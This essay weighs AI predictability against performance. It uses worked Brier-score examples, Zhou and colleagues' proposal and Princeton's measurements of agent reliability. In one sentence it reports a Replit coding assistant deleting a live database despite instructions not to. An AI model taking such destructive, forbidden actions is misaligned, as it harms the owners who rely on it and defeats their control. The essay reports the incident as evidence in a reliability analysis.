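# Should the Predictability of AI Systems Take Priority over Their Performance?

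## What predictability and performance mean, and how they come apart

People who build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes have to choose between a system that succeeds more often and one whose failures they can foresee. A hospital might compare two programs that transcribe doctors' notes. One makes fewer mistakes, but they can appear in any note. The other makes more, but nearly all of them are in notes from a noisy ward, which staff know to check. Researchers disagree about which kind of system to prefer. Zhou, Casares and colleagues put predictability first in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, a proposal that first circulated in 2023 and was published in a journal in 2026. Others reply that people adopt systems for what they can do, and that better systems will become predictable anyway.

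Performance is how often or how well a system succeeds on average over a set of tasks. Developers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed collection of test tasks, and report the share that the system completes. Predictability is how well someone can foresee, before use, whether a system will succeed and behave safely on a given task. If a system has a success rate of 80%, a user can estimate how many of the next thousand tasks it will complete, but it is hard to tell whether it will complete a particular one.

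The difference matters most for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that looked capable in internal tests and then failed in use, including a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The database's owner could not have learned from an average success rate that this task was the risky one.

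### Foreseeing success rather than output

A system is predictable in this sense if people can tell beforehand whether it will do what they need, even if they cannot foretell exactly what it will produce. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, passengers in a self-driving car want to know whether it will get them there safely. They cannot foresee each turn and touch of the brakes, and do not need to. Similarly, a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech hopes for wording that nobody would have guessed, but still wants to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid giving offence and sell the product.

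Part of the reason is the kinds of uncertainty involved. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that no further information removes, such as the movements of other drivers over the next half hour. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information or a poor model of the situation, so better forecasting can reduce it. Forecasting every manoeuvre involves a great deal of aleatoric uncertainty, and forecasting safe arrival involves less, though another car may still swerve without warning.

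It can also be easy to predict a system's output but hard to predict whether that output is correct. Zhou and colleagues describe a program that routes consumer complaints to one of five departments. If it sends every complaint to the same department, anyone can predict its output. But predicting whether that output is correct requires knowing where each complaint belongs, which is the problem the program was supposed to solve.

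All this assumes that people agree on what success is, because a forecast of success is only as clear as the definition it uses. People mostly agree on what makes a car journey successful, but Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the matter is less settled for agents. An agent may reach the correct result by an unsafe route, or deliver something that looks acceptable but breaks an unwritten constraint.

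### Two form readers with the same success rate

Suppose an office tests two programs that extract data from paper forms. Each reads 80 out of 100 forms correctly, so their performance is equal. One, the print-only reader, fails on exactly the 20 forms that people filled in by hand. The other, the erratic reader, also fails on 20, but nothing about a form indicates whether the program will misread it, and it fails on a different 20 when the office runs it again.

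A measure from weather forecasting puts a number on the difference. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote at a time when meteorologists had argued for half a century over what makes a forecast good. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability that a forecaster gave and what then happened, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For N forecasts f with outcomes o,

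B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. A 90% forecast that a task will succeed adds 0.01 to the sum if the task succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

For the print-only reader, the best forecaster looks at each form and says 100% for print and 0% for handwriting. Every gap is zero, and so is the score. For the erratic reader, the best anyone can do is to say 80% for every form. On the successes the gap is 0.2, which squares to 0.04. On the failures it is 0.8, which squares to 0.64. The score is therefore

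0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who instead says 100% for every form gets a worse score of 0.20, and one who always says 50% gets 0.25.

More generally, if a system succeeds at random with probability p, no forecaster can expect a Brier score below p(1 − p). This minimum falls as p approaches 1. For an erratic reader that is right 95% of the time, it is 0.0475, although the reader's failures are as hard to foresee as before. Part of any improvement in the Brier score may come from higher performance alone, so a fair comparison between systems with different success rates has to allow for that.

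A good score depends on two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success, so 80% of the tasks given 80% confidence should succeed. Discrimination is giving higher confidence to the tasks that succeed than to those that fail. Someone who gives every form 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated for both readers and scores 0.16 on both. Lowering the score for the print-only reader to 0 also requires discrimination, which here means looking at the handwriting.

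Rabanser and colleagues give imagined examples of agents that lack each skill. In one, a software team lets an agent block code changes whenever it reports more than 85% confidence that it has found a bug. Its warnings at 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, so it blocks dozens of sound changes. In another, the agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy on average but is near 70% for every warning, so nobody can tell which warnings to believe.

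Predictability also depends on who is forecasting and what they know. Zhou and colleagues define a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected score that any forecaster within a given budget can reach. A clerk who sees the forms before scanning them can predict the print-only reader perfectly. A manager who knows only that a hundred forms have arrived can do no better than give each form an 80% chance of being read correctly, so the two programs are equally unpredictable to the manager. The forecaster may be a person, the system itself or a separate model, called an assessor, that predicts whether the system will succeed.

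The clerk can predict that the program will often misread handwriting, and so gives it the printed forms and sends the handwritten ones to a colleague. Printed forms are the program's operating range, the conditions in which the office predicts that it will work well enough to be used. The clerk is applying a reject rule, which withholds a task from the system when predicted success is too low. The office has no such rule for the erratic reader, so it must check all 100 forms or accept 20 errors. The predictable program is also easier to repair, because a developer who knows that handwriting causes the errors knows where to start.

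This advantage can outweigh a gap in performance. Let c be the cost of having a person read one form, and e the cost of an error that slips through. For simplicity, assume that people make no mistakes and that checking a form costs as much as reading it afresh. With the print-only reader, the office pays 20c and lets no error through. With a better erratic reader that gets 90 of the 100 forms right, the office can either accept ten errors, at a cost of 10e, or check every form, at a cost of 100c. The print-only reader is therefore cheaper whenever an error costs more than two readings. If the erratic reader improves to 99 forms, the print-only reader is cheaper only when an error costs more than 20 readings. When errors cost less than that, the office saves money by using the more accurate program, even though nobody can predict where it will go wrong.

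### Consistency, explainability and reliability

A system is consistent if it gives the same result each time someone runs the same task. Consistency alone does not make a system predictable, though the two are easy to confuse because the erratic reader's inconsistency is what makes its failures hard to predict. A stubborn reader might fail on the same 20 forms in every run, with nothing visible to set those forms apart. Someone with a new batch could predict its failures no better than the erratic reader's, since a list of the forms that failed last time helps only if the same forms come back. The failures of a hopeless reader, which fails on every form, are easy to predict.

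| Form reader | Correct out of 100 | Same result on a rerun | Best Brier score before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print-only | 80 | Yes | 0 |
| Erratic | 80 | No | 0.16 |
| Stubborn | 80 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Hopeless | 0 | Yes | 0 |

Language models sometimes give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine models trivia and science questions. When a model answered incorrectly, they sampled 15 more answers to that question and counted the cases in which all 15 repeated the same wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more.

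Repeated errors were also hard to catch. One common method treats disagreement among a model's answers as a warning sign. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated ones. The largest of these models had 72 billion parameters, and all of them are well behind the current frontier, so the trend with size may not hold for today's systems. These methods also look for errors after the model has answered, which is easier than predicting them. Even so, the result means that a user who gets the same answer several times can't be sure it is right. Checking with a second model may help more than asking the same one again. A larger model from another developer repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one model kept getting wrong in the same way.

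Explainability concerns why a failure happened, such as why a delivery robot didn't bring a parcel. Zhou and colleagues ask whether someone could have anticipated the failure before the robot set off. An engineer may reconstruct from the logs exactly why the robot stopped at a kerb, even if nobody had reason to worry about that kerb beforehand. The clerk can foresee each failure of the print-only reader without knowing how the program works. The complaint router that always picks the same department is about as easy to explain as software can be, but that doesn't help a forecaster say which complaints it will send to the wrong place.

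Reliability has the least settled meaning of these terms. In classical engineering it is the chance that a system will keep doing its job, with no breakdown, over a stated length of time and in stated conditions. The hopeless reader is entirely unreliable by that standard, but it is also entirely predictable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022), a glossary based on an expert panel's concerns, distinguishes reliability from predictability because "failing could be predictable".

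Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the engineering definition can yet apply to AI agents, which face no fixed range of tasks or conditions. They treat reliability as a broader property with four parts: consistency, robustness to small changes such as a reworded request, predictability, and limited harm when the agent fails. This report uses "reliability" in that broad sense from here on. Their measure of predictability, however, is narrower than the definition above, because they ask the agent how confident it is only after it has finished the task. That may be too late to prevent a mistaken refund or file deletion.

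### What "priority" could mean

The claim that predictability should take priority over performance has at least three readings, and they lead to different choices.

On a strict ranking, any gain in predictability outweighs any loss of performance. The hopeless reader is reason enough to reject this ranking. It ties with the print-only reader on predictability and ranks above an erratic reader that gets 99 forms in 100 right, because the erratic reader's best possible Brier score is 0.0099 and the hopeless reader's is 0. Zhou and colleagues accept that a model which always fails is fully predictable, and they look for a balance between the two properties.

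A more workable reading sets a minimum level of predictability that a system must reach before its performance counts. Zhou and colleagues offer a formal tool that fits this reading and also sets a minimum for performance. It finds the largest set of conditions in which expected success is at least ω and the forecaster's expected score is no worse than σ. If the office sets ω at 95% and σ at 0.05, the print-only reader qualifies for the 80 printed forms. The erratic reader that gets 80 right and the hopeless reader qualify for none. An erratic reader that gets 99 right qualifies for every form, which gives some support to those who expect systems to become predictable enough as their performance improves.

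Rabanser and colleagues recommend similar minimum levels for consistency and safety before an organisation moves an agent from an isolated trial into real use. They also keep safety out of their overall average, because a good average can hide rare but catastrophic harm. The drawback of any minimum is that it excludes systems that fall just short, however useful they would have been, and somebody has to decide where to set it.

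Priority could also mean an exchange rate, at which a gain in one property makes up for a loss in the other. The office's calculation with c and e is an example, and it suggests that no single rate suits every use, because the rate depends on how serious an error is. In its weakest sense, priority means choosing the more predictable of two systems that are otherwise equal. Zhou and colleagues write that "all else being equal, more predictable AI systems are preferable", which seems hard to dispute. But this rule settles few choices, because the available systems seldom perform equally well.

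The right reading may depend on the decision. For research decisions about what to build and measure, a strict minimum seems out of place, because developers learn where a new system fails by testing it, and few prototypes would pass at the start. In practice, a laboratory has to decide how to divide money and effort between raising success rates and learning to forecast failures, which is a question of exchange rates.

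A minimum level of predictability makes more sense for decisions about what to release and where, and Rabanser and colleagues would raise that minimum for more autonomous systems. Programmers adopted AI coding assistants despite their uneven reliability, and Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a person reviews the code before it takes effect. An agent that answers customers or runs a database unattended has no such reviewer. The researchers conclude that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable on its own.

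## The proposal that predictability should come first

In an abstract published in October 2023, Zhou and colleagues argue that predictability is crucial for trust, liability, control, alignment and safety, and "thus should be prioritised over performance". The sentence is almost unchanged in the journal version of January 2026. It makes two claims. The first is that five things people want from AI depend on predictability. The second, which is much harder to defend, is that predictability should therefore come before performance.

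### Valid always, on average, or where expected

The proposal differs from two older aims. A provably valid system has been proven correct for every possible input. A probably valid system has a high average success rate, like a car that completes 99.9% of its journeys safely. A predictably valid system, which the proposal favours, may fail often, but people can tell beforehand where it will fail.

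Zhou and colleagues think the first aim is unachievable for general-purpose AI, because nobody has a full specification of what such a system should do. They think the second is not enough, because an average depends on the mix of tasks tested. Burnell, Burden and colleagues illustrate this in *Not a Number* (2022) with an agent that reaches its goal in half of 100 trials. If the testers add 1,000 trials in which the goal is directly in front of the agent, its success rate rises sharply, although it is no better at finding its way.

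The proposal's main example is a set of six imaginary self-driving cars. Each completes 62.5% of its journeys safely, but they fail on different journeys. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, and car B's on how foggy it is. To predict the failures of cars C and D, a forecaster needs to know both. The failures of cars E and F follow no pattern that a simple forecaster could find from those two facts.

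A passenger with perfect forecasts for car A would avoid every trip that would go wrong, but would need another way to travel for 37.5% of trips. The passenger could take the 99.9% car on every trip, but one in a thousand would go wrong without warning. As with the form readers, the choice depends on how serious a failure would be.

### How the formula works

Zhou and colleagues write their definition of unpredictability, Q, as a formula:

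Q(p, ℰ, F_b) = min over p̂ ∈ F_b of 𝔼[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning | For the cars |
|---|---|---|
| i, s, u | A task, a system and a user | A journey, a car and a passenger |
| ℰ | How often each combination of these comes up | The mix of journeys that passengers make |
| V, v | Validity, meaning whatever counts as success, and the value it actually takes | 1 for safe arrival, 0 otherwise |
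| p | The true probability of each outcome | The car's real chance of arriving safely |
| p̂ | A predictor's estimate of that probability | A forecast made before departure |
| F_b | All the predictors that a budget b allows | Models that use at most b facts about the journey |
| S | A proper scoring rule | The Brier score |
| 𝔼 | The expected value, over tasks drawn from ℰ and outcomes drawn from p | The average over many journeys |

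To calculate Q, one scores the forecasts of every predictor in the family over many journeys, averages the scores for each predictor, and keeps the lowest average.

Suppose that half of all journeys are on winding roads, that three quarters of journeys on either kind of road are in fog, and that a car fails exactly when the road is both winding and foggy. It fails on 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% of journeys, so its average is again 62.5%. A predictor with no information about the journey can only give a 62.5% chance of success every time, for a Brier score of 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. A predictor that can use only one fact does best with the type of road. It gives 100% for straight roads and 25% for winding ones, and scores 0.094. With both facts, the score falls close to 0. If the car instead failed at random on 37.5% of journeys, the score would stay at 0.234 however many facts the predictor used.

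The same car therefore has a Q of 0.234, 0.094 or nearly 0, depending on who is forecasting. According to the preprint, some things look unpredictable until someone finds the pattern with a new method. A company can thus make its product more predictable without giving up any performance, by recording the fog or building a better assessor. Giving predictability or performance priority matters only when someone has to choose between systems, or between spending on the system and spending on the assessor.

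The journal version also contains a simpler measure of predictability, in a table about the program that routes complaints to five departments, but some of the figures are wrong. Predictability here is the probability that the best predictor correctly anticipates whether the router will be right about a given complaint. A router that picks a department at random is right 20% of the time, and the table gives it a predictability of 0.20. But a forecaster who predicts "wrong" for every complaint would be correct 80% of the time, so by the paper's definition the figure should be 0.80. The table also gives 0.70 for a router that always picks the fourth department, which receives 15% of complaints. The same forecaster would be correct 85% of the time, so that figure should be 0.85.

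The 0.70 comes from assuming that 30% of the uncertainty in the task is irreducible. That might limit how well anyone can name the right department out of five, but the forecaster answers an easier, yes-or-no question. With the figures corrected, the random router is still the less predictable of the two, as Zhou and colleagues wanted to show, but the gap may be much smaller than in the table. The formula for Q does not depend on the table.

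### Does each of the five goods need predictability?

Zhou and colleagues begin with trust, quoting a European Commission expert group that views it as a set of beliefs about a system's benevolence, competence, integrity, reliability and predictability. On this account, passengers trust a self-driving car because they can judge from the weather and the road whether it will cope. *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo*, an interview published by Hernández-Orallo and Steffen, is more categorical. Hernández-Orallo, the proposal's corresponding author, defines trust as having one's expectations met and concludes that people who cannot anticipate where a system will fail cannot trust it.

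Predictability is necessary for trust as Hernández-Orallo defines it, but other kinds of trust do without it. Airline passengers cannot tell which flight will go wrong. They board because almost none does, so their trust rests on average performance. People also rely on erratic programs if they can undo the mistakes or get their money back. But when a system's performance is mixed, users need to trust it for some tasks and check it on others, and neither a good average nor a refund helps them do that. Hernández-Orallo doubts that users can judge this alone, and Dreyfuss and Raux found in experiments that people's forecasts of AI success were poorly calibrated. Hernández-Orallo wants assessors to warn users, and if users must misjudge a system, he would rather they trusted it too little than too much.

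The argument about liability starts from the principle that someone is at fault, and therefore liable, if a risk was foreseeable and a different decision would have avoided the harm. When nobody can foresee how a system will fail, victims may struggle to prove what caused their injury or who should have acted differently. Zhou and colleagues would count a failure as foreseeable if any diligent method that is available and conceivable could have predicted it, even if the designers did not. This test is demanding, but it stops a company from escaping liability by choosing not to investigate the risks.

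Foreseeability in law, however, concerns a kind of harm rather than each incident. A manufacturer whose cars crash on one journey in a thousand can foresee crashes from that average, without knowing which journeys will end in one. Strict liability, as in the European Union's new product rules, also lets victims claim for a defect without proving carelessness. People harmed by unpredictable systems can therefore still receive compensation. Predictability still helps to settle who was at fault, and it can prevent injuries that could otherwise only be compensated.

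The argument from control depends on how quickly mistakes take effect. Control means being able to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct it, so that it stays within the conditions it can handle. Zhou and colleagues point out that a human driver in a self-driving car can even make things worse if the driver cannot tell early enough when to take over. This is convincing for a car at speed, but less so for a program that drafts letters, because someone can check each letter before it goes out without having predicted an error. The proposal allows for such checks. It distinguishes anticipative predictors, which work before the system runs, from reactive ones, which judge the output before anyone uses it, and describes the reactive task as easier. Backups and spending limits can also contain an agent's mistakes without any forecast, but forecasts are hard to replace when mistakes are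 fast, irreversible or difficult to recognise.

Predictability's link to alignment seems the weakest. Alignment is the extent to which a system pursues what people instruct, intend, prefer or value. Zhou and colleagues imagine a passenger who asks for the shortest way home after a heavy dinner, and a car that takes a gentle detour because winding roads have made this passenger sick before. The useful prediction here is the car's prediction about the passenger. The passenger may welcome the detour even if it is a surprise. A car that always took the shortest road would be more predictable but less aligned. Predictability still helps, because an assessor with the passenger's history could warn that following the request literally would end badly, although the car could also ask what the passenger prefers.

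The best argument for the proposal is safety. A reject rule that keeps cars off dangerous routes can make an imperfect system usable, but it works only if someone can estimate when the probability of harm passes a chosen limit. Other safeguards do not depend on predictability. For example, a light delivery robot that moves at walking pace will do little damage wherever it fails. Serious accidents are also hard to predict because they are rare, which leaves an assessor few examples to learn from. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that modelling rare events takes more than extrapolating an average. A low overall accident rate helps protect people from the accidents that the assessor misses.

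### From precondition to priority

Even if predictability were necessary for all five goods, it would not follow that it matters more than performance. If something is a precondition, we have reason to insist on enough of it. Brakes are a precondition of safe driving, but a manufacturer whose brakes are already good need not spend its next euro on better ones. Performance is a precondition too. The expert group lists competence beside predictability, and a passenger has little reason to trust a car that cannot reach its destination.

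A strict ranking is harder to defend because the proposal lets validity (V) be any outcome that people care about, including safety and fairness as well as accuracy. If V is safety, putting predictability first means caring more about foreseeing accidents than about having few of them. This has some merit, since passengers can avoid a foreseen accident by staying at home, but a car is useless to them if they always have to stay at home. Such a car would have a perfect Q of 0, like the hopeless form reader, and Zhou and colleagues admit that predictability and quality are in tension here.

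Their answer is a Pareto frontier. To find it, one plots every available system by average success and predictability, then discards any system that another beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The hopeless reader drops out once the plot includes the print-only reader, which is equally predictable and usually right. Switching between the remaining systems means giving up some predictability for more average success, or the reverse. To decide how much to give up, a buyer still has to know how serious an error would be.

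The body of the paper defends a milder position than its abstract. The six cars perform equally well, so they can only support preferring the more predictable of two otherwise equal systems. The text makes the same limited claim, with the qualifier "all else being equal". The caption to the cars is also milder in the journal version, where the question is only which scenarios are easy to predict. In the preprint, the question was which car was the most predictable "and hence better". But the abstract keeps the stronger claim, and in discussing trade-offs the paper still calls for a "paradigm shift" towards predictable systems in design, selection and use.

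One way to reconcile these passages is to read the priority as a claim about where research effort should go. Zhou and colleagues call predictability underexplored and say that AI developers have traditionally aimed to maximise expected validity. If they are right, an extra year of work on forecasting failures might achieve more than an extra year on improving average performance. None of the objections above applies to that claim, but it depends on predictability being neglected at present and could stop being true once the neglected work is done.

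### The weaker agent that was not weaker

To show that the trade-off between performance and predictability is real, Zhou and colleagues compare two entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition first held in 2019 in which programs had to find rewards in a simulated arena. They write that Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable, so Juohmaru could be preferable.

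The comparison comes from Burnell and colleagues, who analysed 68 agents on 99 of the competition's simplest tasks and drew a grid for each agent showing its success rate by the size and distance of the reward. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, while Sparklemotion was largely unpredictable across the whole grid. Burnell and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru's greater predictability may make it the better agent to deploy, but they describe the two agents' success rates as similar.

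*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023), which shares six authors with the proposal, reported actual success rates a month before the proposal's preprint appeared. On 69 tasks from the competition, Juohmaru, the agent with the predictable limits, succeeded 54% of the time and Sparklemotion 36%. The two analyses used different numbers of tasks, which may be why the rates looked similar in the earlier analysis, but neither supports the statement that Sparklemotion was more accurate.

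Burden and colleagues also estimated a noise level for each agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, to capture variation in its results that their model could not explain. It was 0.26 for Juohmaru and 0.31 for Sparklemotion, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.13, so the two are hard to tell apart on this measure. BLAI, with 68% success and a noise level of 0.34, and Redstone Blockchain AI, with 58% and 0.20, fit the intended pattern better, though the uncertainty is large for them too. Nobody choosing from the competition would have faced either dilemma, because several entrants succeeded on 99% of the tasks with noise levels of 0.02 or less.

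Noise was low for agents that nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, and it reached 0.48 for one that succeeded about half the time. This gives some support to the view that systems become predictable as they improve. But part of the pattern is arithmetic, since an agent that never fails has no failures to explain, and the agents were simple programs in a toy world.

Burnell and colleagues tested how much knowing a task's features improves forecasts of an agent's success. They fitted their predictors on three quarters of the results and tested them on the rest. A predictor that used only the average success rate of all agents had a Brier score of 0.248 (lower is better). Using each agent's own average instead reduced the score to 0.176. Adding the reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of the agent reduced it to 0.154, and using every recorded feature reduced it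 to 0.148. Knowing the agent's own average therefore improved the forecast more than twice as much as adding all the task features did. This partly conflicts with their remark that a single figure such as 62.5% does not predict performance on new tasks.

### Defences of accurate but opaque systems

Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) defends accuracy against a related demand, that AI systems should be explainable. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and he concludes that evidence of a system's accuracy can matter more than an explanation of its decisions. Hernández-Orallo might not object, since he told Steffen that people easily confuse explanations with after-the-fact justifications, and that predictions are usually easier to check.

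London's argument against predictability works only in part. He wants regulators to confine AI systems to tasks on which tests have shown them to be accurate, which amounts to asking for a predictable operating range. But doctors often cannot tell which patients a drug will help, and they prescribe it anyway if the average benefit is large and the side effects are tolerable. Medicine relies on predictions about groups of patients, whereas Zhou and colleagues emphasize predictability in individual cases.

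*In Defense of the Black Box*, by the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm (2019), accepts opaque systems in three situations: when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, when the system gives the best results available, and when it suggests ideas for people to investigate. The first and third apply almost unchanged to unpredictable systems. If a program proposes a hundred new alloys and five of them work, a laboratory that can test all hundred will find it useful, even though nobody could have predicted which five would work.

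Her point about the best results does not apply so easily here. A program that reads X-rays better than any radiologist may still miss some tumours without warning. A hospital that could predict those misses would send the doubtful scans to a second reader, without having to accept a less accurate program.

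## Whether more capable AI agents have become more predictable

If AI systems become predictable as they improve, developers can work on performance without putting predictability first. The form reader that gets 99 of 100 forms right gives this objection some support, as do the best programs in the Animal-AI Olympics, which left almost no failures to explain. But the form reader is imaginary, and the Animal-AI programs acted in a simple simulated world. AI agents that search the web and change people's bookings are a harder test of the objection. Their success rates have risen quickly since 2024, so we can check whether their predictability has risen too.

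### How the Princeton team tested 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents. The models were released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash), and include small, cheap models as well as ones that reason at length before they act.

Each model attempted two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that most people can answer with a web browser and a few files, though the hardest take six steps or more. τ-bench simulates customer service. The Princeton team used its airline tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated passenger and changes bookings or issues refunds. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Another team had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team kept only the other 26.

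According to the paper, the researchers ran every task five times with the same instructions. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the developer allowed it. Any remaining variation came from things like rounding and server load. They also had another model, GPT-4o, reword each task in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations that real users produce. In separate runs, they simulated faults, such as timeouts, in a fifth of tool calls, or changed the format of the data.

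After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. They defend self-assessment as practical, because companies that sell access to frontier models don't usually expose the internal probabilities that other methods need, and training a separate assessor requires labelled examples. Such an assessor might still find patterns that the agent misses, so a poor score does not prove that the agent's failures can't be predicted.

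### Three measures, worked through on ten refunds

Suppose an agent handles ten refund requests, five times each. Outcome consistency for one request is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. A request scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The agent's score is the average over all ten requests. An agent that settles the same six requests every time and never settles the other four scores 1, while an agent that settles each request in three of its five runs scores 0.04, although both succeed in 60% of their runs.

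To measure calibration, the researchers group tasks with similar stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each group. They average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, and subtract the result from 1. To measure discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and calculate how often the agent was more confident about the success. A perfect discrimination score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

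Now suppose the agent settles six requests and reports 95% confidence in each, then fails four and reports 85%. Its discrimination is 1, because every success ranks above every failure. Its calibration is poor:

1 − (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85) = 0.63

A second agent also settles six of the ten requests but reports 60% every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is no better than guessing. The airline would be better off with the first agent, because once staff noticed the pattern, they could check every request it rated below 90% and catch all four failures. Staff can correct overconfident percentages by looking up how often the agent succeeded when it reported each one, but this doesn't help if the agent gives every task the same number.

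### Better calibration, but uneven discrimination

Over 24 months of releases, Rabanser and colleagues found large gains in accuracy (the success rate) but only small gains in overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is 1 minus the Brier score.

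Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives scores averaged over the two benchmarks, and these support the objection more than the headline finding suggests. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. Across all 15, the correlation between accuracy and reliability is about 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But an extra ten percentage points of accuracy goes with only about 0.026 more reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1.

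The overall score also hides differences between its parts, which are easier to see in three models: Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The GAIA scores come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page, and the τ-bench scores come from its pages *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
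|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Calibration improved on both benchmarks. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, where Claude 3 Haiku had done worse than guessing, but barely changed on GAIA. The most accurate of the 15 agents on GAIA, which answered 79.2% of the questions correctly, had the worst discrimination, at 0.57.

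Rabanser and colleagues think the kind of task explains the difference. An agent on τ-bench has a limited set of actions, and the simulated customer's replies may hint that something has gone wrong. The open web has fewer such clues. The researchers also suspect that developers have deliberately trained their models to be better calibrated, but they cannot confirm this because the companies keep their methods private. If they are right, calibration improved because developers worked on it, not as a by-product of higher accuracy.

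The Brier scores allow a stricter test. As with the erratic reader, anyone who quotes an agent's average success rate, a, for every task gets a Brier score of a(1 − a). The agent's own confidence ratings should beat that, since they can reflect each task and the agent's work on it. On GAIA, only two of the 15 agents clearly do better than their averages. One of them, GPT-5.5, scores 0.20, against 0.23 for someone quoting its average. GPT-5.2 roughly ties, and the other 12 do worse, including the most accurate agent, which scores 0.20 against 0.16. The comparison slightly favors the average, which is known only after someone has tested the agent. Still, a buyer who has tested an agent on similar tasks would usually do better to use its average than its confidence ratings.

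On τ-bench, the researchers found that every agent was severely overconfident. They also tested a kind of reject rule by setting aside the tasks in which an agent had the least confidence and checking whether it did better on the rest. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did better, and the gains were modest.

### Why smaller models can be more consistent

Outcome consistency remains low, particularly on GAIA. Agents that can solve a task often fail when they try it again. They tend to take the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a problem in more ways, so their runs differ more.

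Claude 3 Haiku's high outcome consistency score on GAIA also has a simpler explanation, which is that it nearly always fails. An agent with 12.9% accuracy cannot score below 0.55, even if its few successes are spread as evenly as possible across the tasks. The minimum for an agent with 62.8% accuracy is 0.07. The researchers designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency still partly depends on it, so some of the smaller models' advantage may come from consistent failure.

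The results for robustness are more encouraging. Most agents cope well with simulated faults and changed formats. They cope less well with reworded questions, but newer models seem to handle these better. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku kept 66% of its accuracy when the researchers reworded the questions, GPT-5.2 kept 73% and GPT-5.5 kept 91%.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues measured inconsistency by running models repeatedly on the same tasks. They split the models' error into bias, which recurs in every run like the stubborn form reader's mistakes, and variance, which changes between runs like the erratic reader's. They call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence".

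In every task and frontier model the researchers measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the model spent reasoning and acting. This matters because developers want agents to work for longer without help. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks but were less coherent in several settings, which fits the Princeton finding about consistency. However, incoherence is the share of a model's errors that are random, not the number of errors. If a better model removes most of its repeated errors and a few of its random ones, its incoherence rises even though it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds.

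### How far to trust the Princeton scores

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, for each benchmark. Another scaffold might change the results. They set the temperature to zero, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

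The τ-bench results rest on very little data. The dashboard scores match three runs of each task, not the five the paper describes. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5's discrimination score depends on just 16 failures. The consistency scores imply that seven of the 26 tasks had mixed results across runs with Claude 3 Haiku, six with GPT-5.2 and five with GPT-5.5, while accuracy nearly quadrupled from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5.

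The weights are a matter of judgement too. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and most agents were already close to its maximum, which left the total less room to rise. Progress in reliability therefore looks slower than it might with other weights. Weak agents can also get high reliability scores. One that answered 25.7% of the GAIA questions scored 0.82, the same as one that answered 76.2%.

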